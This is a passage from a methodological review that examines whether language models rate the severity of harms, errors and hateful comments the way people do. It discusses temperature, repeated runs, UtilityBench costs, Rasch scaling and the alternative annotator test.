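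The counts depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. It divides the log-odds between two tokens. If a model chooses jail over home confinement 80% of the time at a temperature of 1, it will choose jail 94% of the time at 0.5 and practically always at 0.1, the setting that Li used. The severity scale is ten times as wide at 0.1 as at 1, even though the model is the same. Comparing the widths of two models' scales is unreliable unless the temperatures match. Marks and Vollberg requested a temperature of 0.5 for every model, but some models don't accept the setting, and the service they used didn't report the temperature it applied.

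Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer. By the time such a model reaches "A" or "B", its reasoning has usually settled the answer, so the probability of one option is close to 1. The uncertainty lies in which line of reasoning the model produces, so researchers have to sample whole replies to measure it. Reasoning might help with tasks such as converting years to days. Li suggests that it may also reduce errors in comparisons, but didn't test this. Since reasoning could also change the severity judgements themselves, it would be sensible to run part of any study both with and without it.

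### Thirty runs are not thirty people

Marks and Vollberg ran each model 30 times in each condition of their main experiments and called the runs "LLM-participants". The runs differed in question order and in random variation in the answers. Some of the results look very precise because all the runs came from the same model. For Gemini 3 Flash, the gap between the ratings of a £1 win and a £1 loss had a 95% confidence interval of 23.6 to 24.9. As Marks and Vollberg point out, such an interval describes that model under those prompts, not a population of people or of models.

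The same problem arises when researchers average several models. If V is the variance between models and W the variance between runs of one model, the average of m models with k runs each has a variance of

V/m + W/(mk)

Suppose ratings of a curfew vary with a standard deviation of 10 points between models and 5 points between runs of the same model. The average over nine models with 30 runs each then has a standard error of about 3.3 points. Treating the 270 runs as independent respondents would understate it at 0.7 points. Doubling the number of runs would hardly reduce the standard error, because almost all the uncertainty comes from having only nine models. The true uncertainty may be larger still, since models trained on similar text are likely to share some of their errors.

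Extra runs don't remove position bias either. GPT-4.1 mini gave contradictory answers for almost exactly 39% of the poem pairs in each of Li's three runs.

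## Do models put harms in the same order as people?

A model can answer consistently and still rank harms in an order that few people would accept, so researchers have to give people and models the same items and compare their answers. Lei and colleagues did this with 1,500 questions from UtilityBench, their test that assigns a penalty to each wrong answer, and found fairly good agreement. Agreement was weaker when people and models ranked harmful text. When they rated faulty descriptions of pictures, the overall correlations were high, but most models rated wrong colours as less serious than people did. A dispute about moral ratings raises the question of how much such agreement matters.

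### Ranking 15,000 mistakes

Half of UtilityBench's 15,000 questions come from 17 existing tests in subjects such as medicine, law and programming. The other half have no proper answer, for example because they leave out essential information, so a model should decline them. To find out which mistakes would do the most harm, Lei and colleagues asked several models what harm would plausibly follow if an ordinary adult relied on a definite but wrong answer.

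A model first sorted the questions roughly into high, medium and low stakes, and the researchers used these groups only to choose which questions to compare. They built 18,750 sets of four questions, so each question appeared in five sets on average. 45% of the sets stayed within one group, 35% connected different groups and 20% were random. For each set, two models from a pool of three inexpensive ones picked the most and least harmful mistakes. If they disagreed, the third model judged the set too, and if there was still no majority, two models from a more expensive pool joined in. The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry scale to the choices.

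For the human check, 25 master's and doctoral students judged 1,500 sets made from the 1,500 selected questions, with three students per set. The students' and models' rankings had a correlation of 0.71. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, students and models put about three pairs in four in the same order, compared with one in two by guessing. The models that ranked Swiss court extracts agreed with each other on about six pairs in seven.

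These rankings depend on how likely a harm seems as well as how severe it would be. One question asks for the best treatment for a 51-year-old woman whose hands tremble, and offers four drugs. How bad a wrong answer is depends on what the wrong drug would do to her and whether she could get it without seeing a doctor. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that judges have to guess at what would follow from an answer, and they think this explains much of the remaining disagreement.

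### Agreement about subjects, or about questions?

A correlation of 0.71 could arise even if students and models agreed only on which subjects are dangerous. Suppose half of the questions are medical and half are trivia. If students and models both ranked every medical question above every trivia question, but their orders within each half were unrelated, the correlation over all the questions would still be 0.75.

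To rule this out, the researchers divided the 1,500 questions into 38 groups, according to the dataset they came from and whether they had an answer, and shuffled the models' scores within each group. If the agreement came only from differences between groups, shuffling would leave the correlation about the same, because each group would keep the same set of scores. In 9,999 shuffles, the correlation never reached 0.71, so the p-value is 0.0001, the lowest possible with that many shuffles.

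So students and models agree to some extent about individual questions, but the test doesn't show how much. With 1,500 questions, a correlation of only 0.1 within the groups would often produce the same p-value. The average correlation after shuffling would be more informative. If it were 0.65, a judge who knew only each question's source would do nearly as well as the models did, whereas an average of 0.3 would mean most of the agreement was about the questions themselves.

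Agreement also rose as Lei and colleagues pooled more judgements, whether from students or from models. One student might imagine that a pharmacist notices the wrong drug, while another imagines that nobody does. Averaging cancels out such differences, as it did in the surveys of crime seriousness. The figure of 0.71 measures agreement between two pooled rankings, and one student and one model would usually agree less. Some of the shortfall from 1 is probably due to noise, which a correction for unreliability would remove.

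### From a ranking to a cost

UtilityBench needs costs as well as an order. Lei and colleagues converted each question's Bradley–Terry value, s, into a cost, L:

L = 2 × exp(s − median s)

Each increase of 0.69 in s doubles the cost. The median question has a cost of 2, and the costs range from 0.07 to 105, a factor of nearly 1,500.

The researchers set the penalty for a wrong answer to the median question at 2, twice the reward for a right answer, to match the extra weight that people give to losses when they gamble. This is more a convention than a measurement, since an experiment in which people win or lose the same sum of money can't show how much harm a wrong answer does. The main analysis also gives a penalty of 2 for declining a question that has an answer, so a model should always guess when the penalty for a wrong answer is below 2, even if it is almost certain to be wrong. When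 the researchers varied the penalty for declining, their ranking of 20 tested models stayed fairly stable between 0.5 and 4, but changed substantially from 16 upwards.

Reading the ratios between the costs as ratios of severity requires a stronger assumption. The exponential of a difference in Bradley–Terry values gives the odds that judges pick one item over the other, not the ratio of their severities. The tremor question has a cost of 14.56, 16 times the cost of a question about the body symmetry of an obscure species. This means only that the fitted scale predicts judges would call the tremor mistake worse 16 times out of 17.

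If the judges' impressions fluctuated twice as much, every difference in s would halve, and if they fluctuated half as much, every difference would double. The same formula would then give these costs:

| Question | Published cost | Less consistent judges | More consistent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best drug for hand tremors | 14.56 | 5.4 | 106 |
| When is evidence hearsay? | 4.77 | 3.1 | 11.4 |
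| What kind of drink are these two cocktails? | 1.07 | 1.5 | 0.57 |
| Body symmetry of an obscure species | 0.91 | 1.3 | 0.41 |

The order is the same in every column, and the students' judgements support it. But the size of the penalties determines when a model should answer. If declining carries a penalty of 2, a model needs to be 48% confident to answer the hearsay question at the published penalty for a wrong answer, 27% with less consistent judges and 76% with more consistent ones. A model that is 60% sure should answer in the first two cases and decline in the third, although the judges' view of the harm is the same in all three.

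The penalties for mistakes also affect which models score best. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the questions that had answers, compared with 62% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, yet Gemini scored higher overall (0.82 against 0.73). This is partly because Gemini was much better at declining questions without answers, and partly because Sol lost more on heavily penalized mistakes. The size of that loss depends on the exponential formula.

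### Ranking harmful text

*Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models on text that was itself harmful. Seventeen pairs of graduate students gave three small models prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. For each of 984 prompts, one pair ranked the three replies from least to most harmful, and gave a 0 to any that were harmless. They considered discrimination, offensive content, leaks of personal information, and encouragement of violence, illegal acts or behaviour such as bullying. Three larger models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B) ranked the same replies by the same criteria.

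The researchers measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, which compares how many items two lists share at the top, then a little further down, and so on. Identical lists score 1. The students' overlap with the models was 0.53 to 0.60, while the models' overlap with each other was 0.70 to 0.79. If this pattern holds generally, adding models to a panel would bring its ranking closer to what models have in common, but not necessarily closer to how people rank harms.

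These scores are hard to interpret on their own. Two complete random rankings of three items would score 0.67 on average if each depth of the list counted equally, and the zeros change this baseline. It is more useful to compare the models with other people. Two of the researchers ranked the replies to 85 of the prompts as experts, and these were the results:

| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
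| Students | 0.66 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.53 |

Atil and colleagues conclude that the models were not on a par with people. That fairly describes how well the models matched the experts, but Claude matched the students about as well as the experts did.

Some of the disagreement may be about where harm begins rather than which reply is worse. Students called between 49% and 61% of each small model's replies harmful, and the larger models called fewer of them harmful. A model with a higher threshold for harm could put replies in the same order as the students but give a 0 to mild replies that the students ranked. This would lower the overlap even though the two orders never conflicted. But some of the disagreement was about which reply was worse. When a prompt asked how to rob someone, Llama rated a reply that described only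 the setting for a robbery as the most harmful, rather than one that explained how to approach the victim.

The task was also harder than the one in UtilityBench. Three replies to the same prompt are often about equally harmful, while a wrong drug is clearly worse than a wrong cocktail. Only one pair of students ranked the replies to each prompt, so averaging couldn't remove their quirks. The larger models in this study date from 2024, and their successors may do better, but a fair comparison with UtilityBench would need the same items and the same number of raters per item.

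### High correlation, different priorities

An overall correlation can hide systematic differences between people's and models' severity ratings. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for such differences using errors in picture descriptions. Getting the colour of a shirt wrong harms nobody, so this isn't severity in the usual sense. But the study varied one type of error at a time, which makes it easy to see where people's and models' judgments differ.

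The researchers took correct descriptions in Chinese and changed a single character to introduce an error about a person's age or gender, or about the colour or type of their clothing. Twenty-five university students rated the faulty descriptions from 0 to 100, where a lower score meant worse quality. They saw some next to the picture and others next to the correct description. Four models did the same task, although two of them could only read text. These are the results without pictures:

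| Judge | Colour error | Gender error | Clothing-type error | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −12.5 | −25.3 | +8.4 | – |
| GPT-4o | +1.3 | −7.9 | +9.0 | 0.78 |
| Doubao | −4.2 | −22.1 | +3.3 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +1.0 | −15.6 | +8.3 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +4.4 | −13.3 | +10.8 | 0.75 |

The middle three columns show how each error's score differs from the score for an age error, so a negative figure means the error was judged worse. People judged a wrong colour much worse than a wrong age, but GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models rated the two about equally. DeepSeek V3 still had a rank correlation of 0.82 with people, mainly because it agreed that gender errors were the worst and clothing-type errors the mildest. Someone who looked only at the correlation would not know to distrust its ratings of colour errors. Doubao ranked the errors in the same order as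 people, but most of its gaps were too small to be statistically significant.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the models have learned social norms about gender but lack the human brain's specialised processing of colour. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation, and people also minded colour errors when they only read about the colours. The gap between colour and age errors did grow with pictures, from 12 to 20 points.

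Whether a model ranks errors as people do also depends on which people it is compared with. In an earlier experiment by Emiel van Miltenburg and colleagues, participants recruited online considered colour errors the worst, followed by gender, clothing type and age. The students in the later study put gender first and clothing type last, so no model's ranking could match both groups.

### Familiar scenarios and reworded ones

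The highest agreement between people and a model comes from moral ratings. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 464 scenarios from earlier psychology studies, which ranged from yelling at a waiter to seriously hurting someone. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. Some researchers took this as a sign that models could stand in for human participants, at least in simple rating tasks.

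Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, argue that a model could get this result without judging the scenarios as people do. The scenarios use phrases that are common in the text models learn from, so a model may have learned which ratings go with which words. To test this, they took 30 of the scenarios and changed a few words, or sometimes a single letter, so that the meaning was very different. Here are some of the average ratings, where positive numbers mean that an act is morally good:

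| Original act → reworded act | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour → on an elderly mosquito | −2.4 → 1.2 | −3.5 → −3.3 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Paying debts before buying things for oneself → before buying food for one's children | 2.6 → −0.3 | 3.7 → 3.8 |
| Breaking a wounded fighter's hand to get information → taking his hand | −2.3 → −1.2 | −3.9 → −2.6 |

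GPT-4o mini rated breaking a hand differently from taking a hand, but it rated shutting out a mosquito almost as harshly as shutting out a neighbour. Across the first eight scenarios in alphabetical order, rewording changed people's ratings by 2.2 points on average and the model's by only 0.5. The correlation between people's ratings and the model's on these eight scenarios fell from 0.99 to 0.43.

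Even the correlation of 0.99 is weak evidence of agreement about which harms are worse, because the eight original acts include three that are clearly good and five that are clearly bad. A judge who gave every good act the same rating, and every bad act another, would also have a correlation of 0.99 with people's averages, without ranking the bad acts at all.

Rewording scenarios is a stronger test because it separates meaning from wording, which normally go together. A judge who understands that the victim is now a mosquito should change the rating, while one who relies on the phrase "closed the elevator door before an elderly" will not. Each scenario is also compared with its own earlier version, so a judge can no longer do well just by sorting the list into good and bad acts.

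The fall in correlation somewhat exaggerates the model's failure. People's average ratings of the reworded acts were closer together, and individuals disagreed more about all eight, perhaps because some of the new scenarios are strange (in one, a man blocks his wife from leaving Earth or meeting aliens). The closer averages and the greater disagreement would both lower the correlation even for a judge who understood the scenarios perfectly. But they can't explain why the model's rating of the beard-cutter hardly changed when his purpose went from shaming to shaving.

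GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2024, so a current model may well spot the mosquito. But Schröder and colleagues also found discrepancies with Centaur, a larger model that other researchers had trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. Different models also reacted very differently to the new scenarios. Schröder and colleagues accept that some older failures, such as confusing opposites, have become less common as models have grown. They also claim that models should be expected to handle new text that resembles their training data, but not new meanings. This broader claim is harder to establish, because failures by some models on some scenarios don't show that later models will fail too. Their advice that researchers check a model against people for every new use doesn't depend on this claim.

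Moral ratings mix harm with blame, but the same test would work for severity. Locking a child in a bedroom for a month is a grave restriction, while locking a child's bicycle in a bedroom for a month is barely a restriction. If a model rates the two as similar, there is little reason to trust its agreement with people on standard lists of harms.

### The same advice for different people

The judges in UtilityBench had to imagine an ordinary adult. *Safe for Whom?* tested how much a model's ratings change when it is given more information about the person affected. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered general questions about health and money, such as how to lose weight without joining a gym. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium and high vulnerability. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each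 answer from 1 to 7, with and without a profile.

| Advice | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Money | 4.8 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

One profile describes a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia. She received advice to weigh herself once or twice a week, measure her waist and eat fewer calories, which is sensible for many adults but could make her relapse. The recommendation that anyone with a history of disordered eating see a professional came only at the end.

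The advice was somewhat better when the question itself included up to five facts about the user. For highly vulnerable users, the average rating rose from about 3 to almost 4, which was still about a point below the rating o3 gave without a profile.

The advice was plausibly riskier for vulnerable people, but the size of the drop is doubtful. The instructions allowed o3 to take off a point for users with many constraints and to add one for users with strong resources, so up to half of the two-point drop could come from the instructions. The researchers also didn't compare o3's ratings with those of human experts, which they call a fundamental limitation.

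The ratings also don't show that o3 considered the same harm more severe for a vulnerable person. The safety score combines the likelihood of harm, its severity and the quality of the advice's warnings. When given a user's profile, o3 was instructed to judge the likelihood and the warnings for that user, but to judge severity "objectively", on the same scale as before. The 17-year-old's score may have fallen because o3 thought she was more likely to be harmed, not because it thought a relapse would be worse for her than for someone else.

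Researchers could test severity alone by keeping the harm fixed and changing only the person affected. They could ask people and models how bad a month under a night curfew would be for a night-shift worker who would lose her job, and for a retired man who rarely goes out after dark. If people's ratings differed more between the two cases than the models' did, the models would be making the same kind of mistake as GPT-4o mini did with the mosquito. They would be responding to the familiar word "curfew" and overlooking how the curfew would affect each person.

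## Do models agree with people about how much worse?

Suppose people give four harms average scores of 10, 20, 40 and 80, and a model gives them 10, 14, 20 and 28. Both rank the harms in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. But by people's scores, the worst harm is eight times as bad as the mildest, while by the model's scores it is less than three times as bad. An ordinary correlation doesn't reveal this difference either. It is 0.99, because the four points lie close to a straight line.

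A log–log slope does show it. The researcher takes the logarithm of every score and fits a line that predicts the model's logarithms from people's. If the slope is b, the model's score grows by a factor of 2ᵇ whenever people's score doubles. In this example b is 0.50, so the model's score grows by a factor of about 1.4 with each doubling. A slope of 1 would mean that the ratios matched. The exponent of 0.60 between Norwegian and Harvard students' ratings of crimes is the same kind of slope, and those ratings had a correlation of 0.96.

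The concordance coefficient measures whether the scores themselves match:

concordance = 2sₓᵧ / (sₓ² + sᵧ² + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

Here sₓᵧ is the covariance of the two sets of scores, sₓ² and sᵧ² are their variances, and x̄ and ȳ are their means. It reaches 1 only if every score is identical. This table compares three possible models with the people who gave 10, 20, 40 and 80:

| Model's scores | Rank correlation | Log–log slope | Concordance |
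|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 20, 28 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 20, 28, 40, 56 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 20, 40, 80, 160 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |

The last model's ratios all match people's, but its concordance is lower than that of the model above it, whose ratios differ from people's. Concordance is therefore useful only when people and models use the same unit, such as a scale with full health at 0 and death at 1. Otherwise, the slope is more informative.

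Noise flattens slopes. If two sets of logarithms have the same spread and a correlation of 0.7, the slope is 0.7 whichever set the researcher predicts from the other, so each judge appears to compress the other's ratios. Reporting both spreads alongside the slope guards against this. The slope also depends on how the researcher asked, since models' ratings of money rose several times faster with the amount when they saw all the sums in one list. And a log–log slope needs scores that people and models meant as ratios, so researchers can't get one from the rank correlation of 0.71 in UtilityBench or from labels from 1 to 5.

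Models shouldn't have to match people's judgments perfectly, because people disagree with each other. Disability weights for the same illness often differ by a factor of two between countries. A fair test compares the gap between a model and one group of people with the gap between that group and another.

### A human scale for hateful comments

Research on hate speech closely examines the spacing of people's and models' judgements, though on an interval scale instead of a ratio scale. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) set out to place online comments on a line with eight levels, from supportive speech through neutral remarks, bias, hostility and dehumanisation to calls for genocide. They paid 11,143 American crowdworkers to answer ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting or called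 for violence. The answers cover 50,070 comments and make up the Measuring Hate Speech corpus.

The scale describes how hateful a comment is, which isn't the same as how badly it hurts anyone. But the project had to solve a problem that affects severity ratings too, because some raters choose "strongly agree" much sooner than others. Kennedy and colleagues used the many-facet Rasch model, which separates the rater from the comment:

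ln(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

On the left are the log-odds that a rater chooses answer k instead of the answer just below it. The terms on the right are:

- θ, the comment's score, which is higher for more hateful comments.
- δ, the difficulty of the question. The genocide question has a high value, because only a very hateful comment gets "agree".
- α, the rater threshold, or how bad a comment must be before this rater chooses a higher answer. Rasch researchers call it the rater's "severity", a confusing name when the subject is the severity of harms.
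- τₖ, the category threshold, or how hard it is to move up to answer k from the one below.

Suppose a comment scores 2, the question has a difficulty of 1 and the category threshold for "agree" is 0.5. For a rater with a threshold of −0.5, the log-odds are 2 − 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so "agree" is 2.7 times as likely as the answer below it. For a rater with a threshold of 0.5, the log-odds are 0, so the two answers are equally likely. These raters will often give different answers even if they see the comment the same way. Kennedy and colleagues therefore require raters to be consistent in how they use the questions, but not to agree with each other.

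If the same rater answers the same question about two comments, the log-odds differ by the gap between the comments' scores (θ), because all the other terms cancel. If the model fits, that gap is the same for every rater and question, so the scores form an interval scale.

The method also requires different people to rate some of the same comments. If someone gives high ratings to comments that nobody else has rated, the comments may be hateful or the rater may have a low threshold. Each crowdworker therefore rated 20 ordinary comments, which other people also rated, and six from a shared reference set that ranged from mild to extreme.

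The comment scores had a reliability of 94%, enough to distinguish five or six levels, fewer than the eight the researchers had proposed. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) analysed 44,813 ratings from the corpus and reported scores from −8.21 to 6.30, with a standard deviation of 2.31.

### Nine models on the same questions

Sachdeva and Boudol put the ten questions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. They first built a scale from the models' answers on 5,990 comments, without using human ratings. This scale ordered the comments much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.916. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the two scales put about seven in eight pairs of comments in the same order.

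The spacing of the questions was less similar. Each question's difficulty is a position on the same line as the comments, so researchers can align the two scales at one question and compare the distances between questions. The questions about respect, attack and insult had similar spacing on both scales, but those about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale. This is more likely to be a real difference at the severe end than an effect of how consistent the raters were. More consistent raters produce a wider scale, and models may well be more consistent than crowdworkers, but that would have widened the gaps at the mild end too. Sachdeva and Boudol compared the comments' scores only by rank, so their results don't show whether models also space the comments differently.

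They next fixed the comments and questions at the positions estimated from people's answers, and estimated where each model's threshold fell among people's. All nine models had lower thresholds than the median person, so they more readily chose the answer indicating more hate. The thresholds ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, a difference of 1.09, which makes Llama's odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring answers about three times GPT-5.4's. Across a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to have higher thresholds, closer to people's. The correlation with an index of general capability was 0.52, so capability accounts for about a quarter of the variation in thresholds. However, many of the models come from the same few companies.

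A single threshold for each model can be misleading, because each model's readiness to choose higher answers varied by question. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of model and question, and 30 of the 90 terms were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce only about nine, even with a 10% cut-off. All nine models were more ready to call a comment hate speech than their overall thresholds predicted, and generally less ready to agree with the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide.

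Two of the largest disagreements illustrate this. One comment swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language, and 65% of people called it dehumanising, compared with two of the nine models. Another described violence against disabled people. People and models agreed that it was violent, but 75% of people thought it called for mass killing, compared with one model. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models interpret the severe questions literally but apply the hate speech label to almost any negative language near the name of a group. They suspect that safety training causes this broad labelling, but didn't test it.

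Someone using these models to monitor a platform could therefore find more hate speech than people would, but classify a smaller share of it as genocidal. Adjusting each model's overall threshold wouldn't correct this, because the two errors are in opposite directions.

### Question order, target groups and unused answers

Reversing the order of the questions, so that genocide came first and sentiment last, raised most models' thresholds. The change was statistically significant only for the four models that scored lowest on the same capability index: Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5. The reversal divided the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring answers by 1.31 for MiniMax and by 1.84 for GPT-OSS. The reversed prompt also left out the example in the dehumanisation question, so order may not explain the whole change on that question.

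Asking each question in a separate prompt had less effect on how the models compared with each other. The rank correlation between their thresholds in the two formats was 0.85. But MiniMax's threshold fell from −0.40 to −1.03, which nearly doubled its odds of choosing the higher answer. Each model gave only one answer per comment, so it is hard to tell how much of any such change would recur in another run.

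The models' ratings also depended on which group a comment targeted. Across 14 groups and nine models, 82 of the 126 differences from the expected thresholds were significant. All the models were more likely to rate comments about Muslims as hateful than people's scores for those comments predicted, and most were less likely to do so for comments about gay people. For comments about Black people, the more capable models were generally less likely than predicted to give hateful ratings, and the less capable ones were more likely. So a model may give different ratings to two comments that people consider equally hateful.

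These results measure how far the models' ratings are from those of American crowdworkers in 2019, who may have been biased themselves. If the crowdworkers tolerated too much hostility towards Muslims, the models' lower thresholds could be an improvement. The Rasch model can show that the two groups of raters differ, but not which group is right.

On the models' own scale, the thresholds between answer options were also out of order for dehumanisation, violence and genocide. For example, if the threshold for moving from "neither" to "agree" is 1 and the threshold for moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" is −1, the most likely answer jumps from "neither" straight to "strongly agree" as comments become more hateful. Several models can make this jump on the same comments, so they can agree closely while using a five-point scale as if it had fewer points. The nine models agreed with each other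 more than people did on every question except genocide, where Krippendorff's alpha was 0.547 for the models and 0.640 for people.

Models can produce disordered thresholds without being confused. A comment usually either calls for mass killing or doesn't, so the middle answers may have little use. People's answers to these three questions also worked better with only two categories. It's better to merge answer categories before calculating anything, because an average on the 1 to 5 scale treats the unused steps as real distances.

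### Why repeated answers can't replace a crowd

Neither high agreement among models nor consistent answers from one model shows that people agree. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, found an extreme case with two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They described a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, and a third person who said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. Each model rated how fair, just, accurate and intelligent this statement was 840 times, on scales from 1 to 7.

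Claude rated the statement 1 for fairness and 1 for justness all 840 times, even though the temperature of 1 allowed answers to vary and the prompts differed in wording and in the order of earlier questions. GPT-4o's median rating was 2 on all four scales. The medians for 348 people in an earlier study were between 3 and 4, where 4 is neutral. Anyone who treated Claude's answers as a survey of 840 people would report that everyone totally condemned a statement that people, on the whole, disliked only mildly.

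The models also missed differences of degree. In a pilot study, they condemned similar statements about butchers, firefighters and construction workers as well. People condemned these less than the statement about doctors, and their ratings of the statement about construction workers weren't significantly below neutral.

A higher temperature might make a model's answers vary as much as people's, but the answers could still be distributed differently. Suppose half of a population rates a restriction 2 and the other half rates it 6, so the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2. A model whose answers scatter randomly around 4 could match both figures while often giving ratings that nobody in the population would give. Its answers would wrongly suggest that people are moderate and uncertain, when they are split into two opposed groups. People's disagreement also varies from harm to harm,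 so researchers who want to use a model's spread should at least check that it is widest for the harms people disagree about most. Even then, they would need the full distribution of people's answers to detect the two groups.

### Five levels and a yes-or-no check

Comparing a model with human experts is good practice, but the comparison has to test the claim the researchers want to make. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots that acted as counsellors to simulated clients. GPT-4o mini rated the harm in each conversation from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (severe harm). The paper counted every rating of 2 or more as a clinically significant failure, although the label for 2 was only "minimal concern".

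To validate the ratings, two experts judged whether the counsellor's behaviour in 100 dialogues was harmful, yes or no. Such verdicts can test only the boundary between 1 and 2, though Lee and colleagues concluded that the five-level scale "captures clinically meaningful distinctions in counselor harm". If GPT-4o mini had assigned ratings from 2 to 5 at random to the dialogues it considered harmful, every agreement figure would have been the same.

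Even at that boundary, the evidence is weak. The published agreement, precision and recall are enough to work out how many dialogues each expert called harmful, leaving out those on which the expert was neutral:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues the expert called harmful | 82 of 91 | 67 of 90 |
| Agreement with GPT-4o mini | 87% | 80% |
| Agreement if the answer were always "harmful" | 90% | 74% |
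| Harmless dialogues that GPT-4o mini also rated harmless | 4 of 9 | 9 of 23 |

GPT-4o mini agreed with expert A less often than labeling every dialogue harmful would have, but it did better than that baseline with expert B. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.33 with expert A and 0.39 with expert B.

To check whether GPT-4o mini favoured chatbots from its own company, Lee and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judge the counsellors' replies again. They found no sign of favouritism, but the two judges agreed about whether replies were harmful in only 41% to 62% of cases, depending on the chatbot. Lee and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to real differences in how the chatbots behaved. Such differences could explain why agreement varied between chatbots, but not why two judges of the same replies disagreed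 so often.

A better check on the five levels would be to show experts pairs of dialogues that the model had rated differently, such as a 2 and a 4, and ask which was more harmful. That would test the order of the levels, but measuring the size of the steps between them would still require a method such as a trade-off or magnitude estimation.

### What the alternative annotator test allows

Researchers often report a correlation or a kappa and then decide for themselves whether it is high enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a rule for deciding whether a model can replace a human annotator. It needs at least three people who have rated the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them, and works as follows:

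1. Set one person aside. For each item, check whether the model's rating or that person's is closer to the ratings of everyone else.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model.
3. Subtract a margin from the person's share, because people cost more than models. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.
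4. If the model's share is significantly higher than what remains, the model beats that person.
5. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose three people rate a harm 40, 50 and 90, and the model rates it 60. The model is about 16 points from the first two people, measured by the root of the average squared difference, while the third person is about 45 points from them. The model is also closer than the first person is to the other two (22 points against 36), and closer than the second person is to the other two (25 against 29). The model does well because 60 is the average of the three ratings. Calderon and colleagues prove that, with this measure of distance, a model that always gives the average is the best possible judge. A model can therefore get a perfect score by giving one fixed answer per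 item, so passing the test is no evidence that it reproduces people's disagreement.

The margin also lets a model pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it replaces. This is reasonable if the aim is to save money, but passing doesn't show that the model is as good as an expert.

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Results also varied within datasets. For pictures of skin lesions, all the models passed on questions about colour but had trouble with questions about shape. None of the datasets asked how severe a harm was, so a severity study would have to run the test on its own items. Calderon and colleagues also warn that a model is less likely to pass when annotators disagree strongly, because it is harder to tell whether the model or a given annotator is closer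 to the rest. They recommend developing other methods for inherently subjective tasks, which may include many severity judgements.

A model can also be close to people's ratings without distinguishing between items as people do. When models rated summaries of texts from 1 to 5, Mistral 7B's ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o. Yet Mistral did at least as well as a randomly chosen person on 62% of items, and GPT-4o on only 48%. Calderon and colleagues think this is partly because some ratings were much more common than others. If most summaries get a 5, a judge who gives almost everything a 5 will usually be close to people's ratings but won't help anyone find the bad summaries.

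The same problem affects ratios. If the model that compressed people's scores of 10, 20, 40 and 80 has all its scores multiplied by 1.7, so that its geometric mean matches theirs, its scores become about 17, 24, 34 and 47. Suppose individual people typically differ from the group's average by a factor of two in either direction (a standard deviation of one doubling). If the panel is large and the researcher measures distance in logarithms, the model will be closer to the group than a randomly chosen person about 63% of the time. With enough harms like these, it would pass the test, even though it rates the worst harm as less than three times as bad as the mildest and people rate it as eight times as bad.

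A model like this could sensibly substitute for one more annotator, but not for the whole panel. Averaging a hundred people's scores would remove most of their individual scatter and bring the ratio close to eight, whereas it would stay at 2.8 after averaging a hundred of the model's answers.

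## Do severity judgements predict choices?

Comparing a model's severity ratings with people's tests only whether their answers agree. A harder test is whether people and models make choices that match their own ratings. Someone who rates jail as worse than home confinement should choose home confinement when offered either, and should give up more money, time or points to avoid jail than to avoid home confinement.

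### What counts as a failure

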